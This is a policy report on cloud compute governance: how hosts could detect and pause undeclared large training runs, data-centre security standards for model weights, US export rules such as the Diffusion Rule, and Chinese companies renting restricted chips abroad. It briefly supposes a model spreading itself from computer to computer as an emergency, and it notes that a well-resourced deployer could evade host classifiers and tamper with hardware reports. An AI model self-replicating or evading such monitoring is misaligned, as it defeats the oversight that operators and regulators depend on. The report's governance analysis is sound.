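Suppose a law requires developers to notify a regulator before a training run above 10^26 FLOP. A customer rents 40,000 H100s for three months and declares that it will use them to serve an existing model to users. Two weeks later, the cloud provider's classifier flags the work as training because the chips exchange data at regular intervals and hardly any traffic leaves the cluster.

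The host should first ask the customer for an explanation, as a bank does about an unusual payment. It has time to ask because the customer can't have passed the threshold yet. Even at full 8-bit speed, 40,000 H100s can do only about 9.6 × 10^25 operations in two weeks. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a series of small experiments before the service opens. The customer could support its answer with a signed hardware report, or show that it has notified the regulator after all.

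If the customer doesn't answer, the host can send a formal warning with a deadline and refuse to supply more chips. It can then slow the job by withdrawing some of its chips, which delays when the run could pass the threshold and gives the regulator time to investigate. The next step is suspension, in which the host would stop the suspect job but leave the customer's other work running. It would close the whole account only if the customer moved the job elsewhere within it. The host would keep the files, since a customer that wins an appeal needs its model back.

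*Governing Through the Cloud* lists most of these measures and calls for a way to appeal, but does not set out the procedure. Governments would first have to decide when a provider may refuse service, whom it should tell and which decisions the regulator should make.

A mistaken pause in training is expensive but usually reversible. Stopping 40,000 chips for a day wastes 960,000 chip-hours, or about $1.9 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, and during a long pause the developer could lose its lead over a competitor. But developers regularly save their progress and can resume from the last copy. A mistaken cut-off does more harm when the chips are serving users, because every business that relies on the model loses it, including hospitals and banks that don't know which company hosts it. Nayara Energy's loss of its email in 2025 was a small example.

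Waiting is also risky, because a host can't take back a model that the customer has finished and downloaded. There is a good case for letting a host pause a suspicious training run for a few days without a regulator's order, while requiring an order to switch off a public service except in an emergency. A model spreading itself from computer to computer would be such an emergency, though only a managed platform could switch off that model without shutting down anything else.

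The appeal should go to somebody other than the host. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their own AI models or own shares in developers, so a host may be ruling on a competitor or a company it partly owns. Whoever hears the appeal would need the readings behind the alarm, because a classifier's score doesn't show what triggered it. The law would also have to say who pays for a mistake. Hosts will hesitate to suspend anyone if they have to pay, but they have less reason to be careful if customers do. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators and hosts to disagree over the classifier's settings too, since a regulator would accept more false alarms to catch every run, while a host would want fewer to avoid bothering legitimate customers.

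### Which measures are ready, for training and for inference

Ansari's April paper rates 20 hardware measures, mainly for training, by how close they are to use. A companion paper, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), does the same for 20 inference measures. The inference ratings matter most to hosts.

| Measure | Training, April 2026 | Inference, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usage and billing records | Ready | Ready, for every request |
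| Recognising the type of work | Ready with cooperative customers, near-term against evasion | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Ready for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | Speculative |
| Identifying customers | Near-term | Ready for account holders, which is less than full KYC |
| Signed hardware reports | Needs research | Near-term |
| Refusing or limiting access | Ready | Ready |

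In the September paper, "ready" means that a major company already sells the underlying technology, and 15 of the 20 inference measures qualify. The rating doesn't mean that a measure would withstand an attempt to cheat. Some of the April ratings are also dated. Ansari wrote then that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against evasion or published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The studies from June to October produced the first figures for both, but only on small machines or in simulation, so the "near-term" rating still looks about right.

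Inference has become more important to regulators because developers can now improve a model's answers without further training, by letting it reason longer or try many times. The thresholds in the EU's AI Act and Order 14110 count only training compute. Ansari argues that the case for using hosts as intermediaries also applies to inference, since the same companies supply the chips, but that nobody has worked out how this would operate.

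Record keeping and enforcement carry over best to AI platforms, which already measure how much text goes in and out with every request, identify the account behind it and cap that account's use. Anthropic's limits, for example, range from 50 requests a minute for new customers to 4,000 for established ones. Platforms could lower a cap or suspend an account at a regulator's request without any new technology.

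Verification carries over less well from training to inference. A training run is one long job by one large customer, and a host can ask about it in advance. Inference consists of a huge number of short requests, many of them sent by other programs, and each may be harmless on its own. Counting requests shows how heavily people use a model but not what they use it for. Learning that requires reading the requests, which intrudes on privacy much more than measuring the power of a training cluster. The developer or a managed platform can read them, but a company that only rents out chips normally can't. OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps them for 90 days in its standard service.

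Training and inference are also becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, so a training run can include long periods that look like inference. A host that exempted inference from its checks might miss part of such a run.

The measures also work less well when the company serving the model breaks the rules. A host can still limit a customer that has removed a model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, because account limits are applied outside the model. But Ansari rates none of the 20 inference measures as adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Such a deployer could tamper with the hardware reports or lie about which model it was running.

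## Security requirements for data centres that hold AI chips and models, 2024 to 2026

A compute provider has to protect its customers' models from theft, which can happen even if it identifies every customer and monitors every machine. It also has to keep its chips from reaching buyers who aren't allowed to have them, whether through thieves, dishonest staff or the owner itself, and protect the service from sabotage, such as an attack on the power supply or a hidden change that makes a model misbehave.

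Chips and model weights need different protection. A count of the servers will reveal that one has been stolen, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. A model with a trillion weights stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The US Bureau of Industry and Security argued in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, that even one leak of an advanced model would be extremely dangerous because it would be hard to stop the file from spreading around the world.

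### How host and customer divide the work

Cloud companies usually divide security duties with their customers under an arrangement they call "shared responsibility". The host secures what it controls and the customer secures the rest, so the host's share grows as it runs more of the customer's system.

| What the customer rents | The host secures | The customer secures |
|---|---|---|
| Space in a data centre | Building, power, cooling and entry | Its servers and everything on them |
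| Bare-metal servers | The same, plus the hardware and the network between servers | Operating system, software, logins and data |
| Virtual machines | The same, plus the software that keeps customers apart | Operating system, software, logins and data |
| A model on a managed AI platform | The same, plus the operating system, the model's weights and the software that runs it | Its logins and keys, and what its staff and programs may do |

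In 2019 a former Amazon employee got through a firewall that the US bank Capital One had set up wrongly on Amazon's cloud, and took data on about 100 million people. A banking regulator fined Capital One $80 million. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge logins and read the email of US officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Microsoft's affected customers could have done little to prevent this, because Microsoft was responsible for the key.

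When an AI developer rents virtual machines, it is responsible if a thief copies the model weights using a researcher's stolen password, but the host is responsible if one of its own administrators steals them. On a managed platform, the cloud company holds the weights, so the developer depends on it for nearly all of their security.

### RAND's five levels

Until 2024 there was no common scale for how well a company protected its models. Nearly everyone now uses the one in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It defines five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

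| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, making the theft a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

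Each level is defined by the attackers a system can stop, so a company can't prove that it has reached one by completing a checklist. The report recommends measures for each level, but a system might have them all and still fail to stop one of those attackers. The levels also cover only the theft of weights, so a data centre could reach SL4 and still lose chips to a corrupt buyer or lose power in a storm.

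Developers disclose their security targets more readily than their test results, since the results would help an attacker. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It did not promise to stop a government that targeted it specifically, so its aim was close to SL3 and well short of SL5. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's levels and recommends higher ones as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. Practice has sometimes been worse than these targets suggest. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, though the speaker expected weights to move increasingly into data centres.

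In 2024 a RAND team thought that defending against the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. A 2026 draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, sets out detailed requirements and argues that AI data centres need their own standard, which should be easy to update and shouldn't slow researchers more than necessary. The draft was a first revision, and no leading provider or developer has publicly shown that it meets SL5.

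### The data-centre VEU programme of October 2024

The United States could make foreign data centre operators improve their security because they wanted its chips. In October 2023 it extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to many countries besides China, including the Gulf states, so a data centre in Abu Dhabi needed a licence for every batch. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began allowing data centres that satisfied the US government about their security to become validated end users (VEUs), which could receive chips without those licences (Federal Register, 2024). Data centres in China and other Group D:5 countries were not eligible.

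An applicant had to describe its guards, locks, login controls, staff vetting, network and plan for responding to a break-in. It also had to list its current and potential customers and any business with parties on US sanctions or export lists. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments would review the application and look for assurances from the host country's government that the technology would be safe there.

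BIS would then set conditions based on the risk. Its examples included keeping out anyone who worked for a company on the Entity List, limiting how much computing power the site supplied to customers from countries of concern, and admitting US inspectors. Every six months the data centre would report its stock of chips, its customers and what they used the computing for. A host that rents out processors would find that use hard to report, because it normally sees only how busy the processors are.

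BIS designed the programme to be small and expected only ten applications. Three and a half months later, in the last week of the Biden administration, it rebuilt the programme as part of a worldwide system.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's limits on chips

The AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. Companies from the United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Japan, Taiwan and Germany, could generally buy chips for use in those countries without a licence. China and the rest of Group D:5 remained almost completely barred from buying them. All other countries, including 17 of the EU's 27 members, faced limits.

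Here are those limits in H100s, at 15,832 TPP per chip:

| Route | Limit in TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer | 26.9 million a year | About 1,700 a year |
| Ordinary licences, for all buyers in a country together | 790 million in total up to the end of 2027 | About 50,000 |
| National VEU, per company in each country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
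| Universal VEU | A share of the company's own computing power | Depends on the company |

A country could double its limit of 50,000 chips if its government gave the US government suitable promises to protect them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips held by a national validated end user (VEU) did not count towards the country's limit. A Brazilian cloud company that met the security conditions could therefore have had over six times as many chips by 2027 as all the unapproved buyers in Brazil combined. BIS kept the national limit small to push companies to apply for VEU status. It set the VEU limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need.

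Universal status was for companies from the United States and the 18 allies. One approval would let them build data centres almost anywhere outside Group D:5, but they could put no more than 25 per cent of their computing power outside the allied group and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 at home and could put up to 70,000 in India. It could also put 70,000 each in Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, but another 70,000 in a fourth such country would take it over the 25 per cent limit.

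A company needed a separate approval for national status in each country. It also had to show it could verify that its chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby, since responses from a chip that had moved far away would take longer.

### What an approved data centre had to do

The rule set detailed conditions for both kinds of VEU. These remain the most complete security requirements that the US government has written for AI hosts in other countries.

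The building could not have windows around the servers. It needed a way to detect tampering with the equipment, and either guards on patrol day and night or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. The host also had to plan for attempts to seize the chips. For chips in transit, it had to agree a shipping plan with the supplier, record who had them at each stage and report any theft or loss within 30 days. It had to wipe and dispose of old chips in a way that others could verify.

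The computer systems had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's programme for approving cloud services, plus nine extra controls. The weights of the most advanced models had to be stored on devices that held no other organisation's data. For each connection to the weights, the host had to work out how fast data needed to leave and block any faster transfer. If a thief could copy the model within six months at the permitted speed, the connection had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one that only let users send questions and receive answers.

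Copying the 2-terabyte model over six months would require a speed of about 127 kilobytes a second. An office network is far faster, and about 300 people reading a chatbot's answers at the same time could receive as much data if each got 100 tokens (word fragments) a second at four bytes per token. A popular service would therefore always exceed that speed, and its safety would depend on the interface releasing only answers. Anthropic used a similar defence in 2025, limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights.

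A host could not give unescorted access to anyone on a US sanctions list or anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services. People who had worked for Chinese companies needed extra vetting. The host had to have a programme to detect insiders who might steal or help others steal.

The host had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in China or elsewhere in Group D:5, and it could have no ties to those countries' militaries. It also had to report Chinese investors, apart from very small holdings in some publicly traded companies. An American host would have found the equipment rule fairly easy to meet, since it seldom used such equipment. A host in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, where Huawei had sold widely, could have had to replace part of its network.

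When different companies owned the chips, ran them and guarded the building, BIS required the owner of the chips to apply. A separate operator needed its own approval, and the owner had to name the other companies and could be required to get written assurances from them. This is sensible because companies that share responsibility could otherwise each assume that another was dealing with a risk.

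### Controls on weights, and a warning to hosts

The rule was also the first to put model weights under US export control. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Sending these weights abroad would need a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for destinations outside the allied group. Companies from the group could store weights in most other countries without a licence if the site met the rules on buildings, computer systems and staff. BIS put no new limits on foreign users' access to models through apps or programming interfaces.

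The control also covered models made abroad if developers trained them on chips that BIS regulated. But it exempted published models, and any unpublished model that took less training than a model as capable as the best published one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model. The exemption would have covered more models as published ones improved, and hosts would have had to guard only models more capable than any published one.

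A Brazilian company's American subsidiary could rent chips in Virginia, train a model above the threshold and send the weights to its parent in São Paulo in seconds. BIS told hosts to treat such a customer as a "red flag" and ask whether it intended to export the model. If it did, the host would have to apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one. A host that ignored the red flag could be guilty of helping the customer break the law.

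In 2009 BIS told cloud companies that a customer's download did not make them exporters. The later warning didn't reverse that, but it left them less protected, because a host that wasn't the exporter could still be an accomplice. The warning also relied on hosts knowing when a customer had passed 10^26 operations, which they can estimate only roughly from their invoices.

Hosts in allied countries also faced a limit on renting out chips. To buy chips without a licence, a German cloud company would have had to certify that it wouldn't rent a customer from outside those countries enough computing to train a controlled model, unless BIS agreed. An approved VEU couldn't rent that much computing to such a customer either. Both could still rent out chips for running models. In November 2026, BIS again attached a rental limit to chip sales, this time for different customers.

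### Rescission, and the conditions that remain

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 to meet its strictest requirements for buildings, computers and staff. Neither deadline took effect. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Morrison Foerster reports that industry and allied governments had objected strongly to the rule.

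The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies had to judge how much of it they could safely ignore. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The confusion also affected older rules. Crowell & Moring attribute the doubts about chip sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad to this incomplete rollback. BIS settled those doubts in May 2026.

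The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally ended the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the rule "has never been enforced". This also removed the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster name two parts that BIS kept: an exception for companies that make or store chips rather than use them, and a provision that extends US jurisdiction to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, whatever their destination.

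The data-centre VEU programme is older than the Diffusion Rule, and BIS describes the rule's rescission as removing the changes it made. Those changes included the universal and national categories, their limits and the long list of security conditions. The programme most likely returns to its October 2024 form, in which BIS writes conditions for each data centre. An applicant would still have to describe its security and customers, win its government's support, admit inspectors and report every six months. It would no longer have to meet a fixed standard such as FedRAMP High, although BIS could write that standard into an approval.

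Individual licences can carry conditions too. In January 2026 BIS made some for sites in China that wanted certain chips.

### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with one government at a time. During the president's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would run data centres there. The White House said the UAE would bring its national security rules closer to American ones and protect American technology from diversion.

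In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements, which BIS would oversee. The announcement didn't list those requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether they are stricter than the Diffusion Rule's.

Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024 gives some idea of what Washington wants. The two companies signed a binding security agreement and gave assurances to the US and UAE governments. Press reports said G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Nine months later, removing Chinese suppliers was also a condition of VEU status.

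The United States can enforce such terms by refusing the next export licence, which the Gulf states still need for advanced chips. This works well while a host wants more chips, but less well once a data centre is finished, because its chips will be useful for years. A negotiated deal can also fit a country's circumstances better than a worldwide list. But other hosts can't prepare for terms they haven't seen, and the current administration or a later one can trade security away for something else.

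### Duties under cloud standards, European law and contracts

The United States has no general law that sets a security level specifically for commercial data centres that hold advanced models. FedRAMP binds cloud companies that sell to federal agencies, but it covers only the services they submit for approval. If a company runs its approved government service in separate data centres, the approval shows little about the security of the building where a private developer trains its model.

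The EU regulates hosts directly through its NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law that member states had to adopt by October 2024. Cloud companies and data-centre operators must manage risks to their systems, including risks from suppliers, and their senior managers can be held liable. The companies must warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. For the most important companies, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive is much broader than the American chip conditions. It protects hospitals' records and online shops as well as AI, and puts more emphasis on keeping services running. But it sets no special security level for sites that hold valuable model weights, so a host that follows ordinary good practice might comply while remaining far below SL4.

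Other laws put the duty on the developer. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to secure the models and their physical infrastructure. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, these companies specify which attackers, including insiders, they intend to stop. The code, like the Diffusion Rule, exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold BIS had used.

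A developer that rents its chips can't meet these duties alone, so it needs contractual promises from the host, for instance about who may enter the server room, how quickly the host will report a break-in and whether the host's own staff can reach the machines. If the host breaks a promise, the developer can sue it, but the regulator will usually pursue the developer. A landlord that has a contract only with the cloud company has no direct obligations to the developer, so the cloud company has to include the same terms in its contract with the landlord.

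OpenAI and Anthropic can insist on such terms because they each rent so much hardware that a host would be very reluctant to lose their business. A start-up normally has to accept the host's standard contract. Few start-ups have a model that a state would want to target, but one that did would be easier to attack than its larger competitors.

### What stronger security costs

The cost of a security rule depends heavily on the threat it is meant to stop. Counting chips and checking their location is cheap and directly addresses diversion. Dedicated storage for weights is also cheap, since even a 2-terabyte model takes up a tiny part of a large data centre. Vetting everyone with access is slower and excludes some good engineers. Protection against the most capable states costs the most, because a host must guard against compromised hardware and insiders as well as attacks on its network.

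Time may be a bigger concern than money. The Diffusion Rule would have required a universal VEU to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data centre. That is about half a generation of AI clusters if a generation lasts 12 months, as BIS assumed. A well-organised company could have avoided losing the whole period by giving notice while the building was still under construction. Replacing a network or creating a vetting programme would be harder to fit into the schedule.

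A model's weights are only as secure as the least secure site that holds a copy. If a developer runs its model from ten data centres and nine of them reach SL4, a state will attack the tenth. Raising the standard at one host therefore does little unless the others follow, which is a good reason to set the standard by law. The alternative is to keep the weights in fewer places, as RAND's team recommended. That also costs money, because a service that runs from few sites is slower for distant users and easier to knock out.

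Even perfectly protecting model weights would leave other secrets exposed. In a later report, RAND extends its five security levels to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and are much harder to contain than a file of weights. A rival state that couldn't steal a model might still learn enough from these insights to train a similar one, if it had the chips.

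The case for SL4 or higher is strongest for the few data centres that hold unpublished models well ahead of anything free to download, because the states most likely to want such a model have the means to try to steal it. The same requirements would be wasted on a site that serves only published models, since anyone can already get the weights, though the site would still need to protect its valuable chips and stay online for its customers. The Diffusion Rule partly reflected this difference by exempting published models from its control on weights, but it required FedRAMP High at every VEU data centre, whatever models it held.

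## How restricted companies rented advanced chips, 2022 to 2026

A data centre can rent all its chips to a company that the United States bars from buying them, without the chips leaving the building. Until November 2026 this was usually lawful, because BIS did not treat renting as an export.

The difference between buying and renting chips began to matter in October 2022, when BIS restricted sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and faster chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with nearly the same computing speed but slower connections between chips. BIS restricted those too in October 2023. At the end of that year, a Chinese company could rent a full H100 but could no longer buy even an H800. Nvidia's next Chinese version, the H20, had about 15 per cent of the computing power of the standard H200, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article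 in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk.

In the October 2023 rule, BIS asked for public comments on infrastructure as a service because it worried that Chinese customers would rent machines to get around the chip controls. It made no general rule on renting for another three years, and most of what the public learned about such rentals in the meantime came from journalists.

### Shenzhen University and the procurement papers

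In August 2024 Reuters reported that it had reviewed more than 50 tender documents from Chinese public databases and found at least 11 state-linked organisations that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services (reprinted by VOA as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*). One of them, Shenzhen University, recorded in a March 2024 document that it had spent 200,000 yuan ($27,996) on an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account to use servers with A100 and H100 chips for an unspecified project.

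The university got the account through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology. Three other organisations that named AWS in their tenders also used intermediaries. It is unclear whether Amazon knew who was using the chips. Amazon said only that it complied with all applicable US laws. Renting out the chips did not break those laws.

The purchase was also small. Even at $2 an hour per chip, the money would have paid for about 14,000 chip-hours, or 19 chips for a month. That is enough for a research project but far too little to train a large language model.

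In March 2024 the Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China sought far more chips, asking for 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips. A computing company in Hefei won the contract in April. BIS put the university on the Entity List in May for other reasons, including its work on quantum computing. Reuters couldn't find out whose cloud supplied the servers. They may not have come from a foreign cloud, since Chinese companies could lawfully buy A100s until October 2022 and, by ChinaTalk's estimate, had bought nearly 200,000.

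Other buyers wanted access to models. Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. A state-backed centre for chip-design software spent 600,000 yuan on an AWS account to use Anthropic's Claude 3, according to Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud*. Anthropic said it did not allow customers in China to use Claude, but it depended on Amazon and Amazon's resellers to enforce the ban. After Reuters contacted Amazon, it added notes to dozens of its Chinese-language posts saying that some services were unavailable in its China regions, and deleted several promotional posts, including one about a Chinese gaming company that used Claude.

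### Leases in Southeast Asia and Japan

Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese firms Nvidia servers in data centres outside China. But the best-documented large leases are in Southeast Asia and Japan.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes two cases. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in an Indonesian data centre. The Wall Street Journal revealed this in November 2025 and reported that the company was training AI for finance and science. In December, the Chinese technology company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips.

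ChinaTalk counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so INF Tech had the equivalent of roughly 5,750 H100s and Tencent 37,500. At 34 per cent utilisation and 16-bit speed, Tencent's chips could perform almost 10^26 operations in 90 days, close to the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's revoked order on AI. Tan considers INF Tech's cluster big enough to fine-tune a leading model but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. That is fair for the leading models of 2026, but on the same assumptions the cluster could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

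Both leases were lawful, and Tan notes that they would have been lawful even if the data centres had been in the United States. A host that leases thousands of chips to one customer would normally know who that customer was, but US law didn't require it to refuse the customer or tell anyone.

Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have also used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*, on negotiations for the generation after Blackwell, points out that renting has disadvantages, since a tenant may have to share capacity and wait for someone else to install it.

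### Diversion, and the allegations against Megaspeed

A rented chip stays in a country where its owner may lawfully keep it. Diversion, which means sending a chip somewhere the export rules forbid, was illegal throughout this period. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its co-founders, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of servers, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). The charges are unproven, but nobody disputes that the alleged conduct would be a crime.

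Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is harder to classify because critics accuse it of smuggling as well as renting to Chinese customers. It began in 2023 as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which summarises an October 2025 New York Times investigation. Megaspeed quickly bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Most came through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States had sanctioned for helping China's military.

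The Times reported that the chips appeared to serve customers in China remotely. If that was all Megaspeed did, it was probably as lawful as Tencent's lease in Japan. The allegation that chips themselves went to China is much more serious. In December 2025, Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* relayed evidence that the company had imported far more hardware than it appeared to be using. Megaspeed had also told investors in 2024 that it had built its largest cluster in an unnamed "specific area". A Chinese company with the same branding was advertising jobs near Shanghai to work on restricted chips. These clues justify an investigation but don't prove smuggling, and Malaysia's trade ministry said it had seen no clear evidence of violations.

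Nvidia checked Megaspeed and said it was legally qualified to buy the chips, had no shareholders in China and showed no signs of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get USD2 billion*. Former US officials told the Times that the company's Chinese links should have ruled out the sales anyway. Nvidia's ownership check could not establish who was renting Megaspeed's chips.

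Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department in October 2025 to investigate Megaspeed, and Singapore's police confirmed that they were investigating suspected breaches of domestic law, Cherney reported for Reuters. Commerce put Megaspeed and its affiliates on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The public still did not know whether any chips had reached China, how many, or by what route, according to ChinaTechNews' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is legitimate. It has opened an internal investigation, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026).

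The listing does not recover the chips that Megaspeed already has in Malaysia and Indonesia, and Singapore can't easily trace them. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the chips had passed through Singapore to other countries, where his government could not investigate everything that happened.

### Why journalists found what regulators missed

Reporters found Shenzhen University because public bodies in China post their tenders online. Private companies such as INF Tech and Tencent do not usually do this, so procurement papers show many small purchases by universities but few of the large commercial leases. Universities can also easily leave the name of the chip out of a tender if they expect foreign reporters to read it.

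The customer checks that Commerce proposed in January 2024 would not have done much better. Amazon would have had to make sure that Yunda identified Shenzhen University, but Commerce would have had to ask for the university's name to get it, and the purchase was far too small to count as a large training run. The proposal did not cover foreign hosts, such as those in Indonesia, Japan and Singapore.

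In August 2026, BIS was mapping how Chinese companies lawfully rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, prompted the review, which came almost three years after BIS had asked for comments on the subject.

### Estimates of how much Chinese companies rent

Outside researchers have had to work from news reports, company accounts and guesses. This table gives their estimates in H100 equivalents, with smuggled and purchased chips for comparison. The sources are ChinaTalk, King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

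| How Chinese companies got the computing | Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented | ChinaTalk | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Rented | King | Near 670,000 | 670,000–9 million |
| Smuggled | ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Smuggled | Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Bought legally from foreign makers | ChinaTalk | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | ChinaTalk | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |

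ChinaTalk used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the total amount of rented computing. Its researcher gave each known or suspected cluster a plausible range of sizes. The range was narrow for INF Tech, whose chip count is known, and wide for a cluster that ByteDance uses with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. The researcher also added a multiplier for undiscovered leases, an estimate ChinaTalk calls "the mother of all uncertainties". The program then picked a random value from each range, calculated the total and repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. The method is sensible, but it provides no evidence about undiscovered leases, so that estimate remains a guess.

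King's lower figure is the computing that Chinese companies are reported to rent. For the upper figure, King started with the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then removed sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds, which left about 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American AI developers use left 11 million, and further deductions left 9 million. That is the total available for anyone to rent, so the upper figure would be correct only if Chinese companies rented all of it. King thinks the true amount is probably close to the lower figure.

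The two rental estimates are fairly close, but both rely heavily on press reports, so they could easily be wrong in the same direction. A second ChinaTalk article used the computing that Chinese models need to estimate a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents, almost exactly the sum of the first article's four categories. This partly supports the total but doesn't show how much of it was rented.

If ChinaTalk's central figure is right, rented chips supply over a third of China's AI computing, more than twice as much as smuggled chips. The rented share would equal about 60 per cent of OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025. It may also grow quickly. In October 2026 the Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put rented computing at 1 million H100 equivalents for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

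Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their latest models on this kind of capacity. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use much of it for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data between China and distant data centres. That delay probably matters little, since during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the cluster.

Cloud companies could settle much of the uncertainty with their customer records. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers what share of their computing served companies headquartered in China, and none would answer.

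### Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers

Nvidia had apparently begun to restrict these rentals before the government did. On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times, citing five sources, reported that Nvidia was telling cloud companies to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, the limit applied only to new contracts and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

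Three people told The Information that Nvidia had not applied the limit as a rigid rule, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026). A host in Singapore still complained that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States, and said strict enforcement could force it to shrink.

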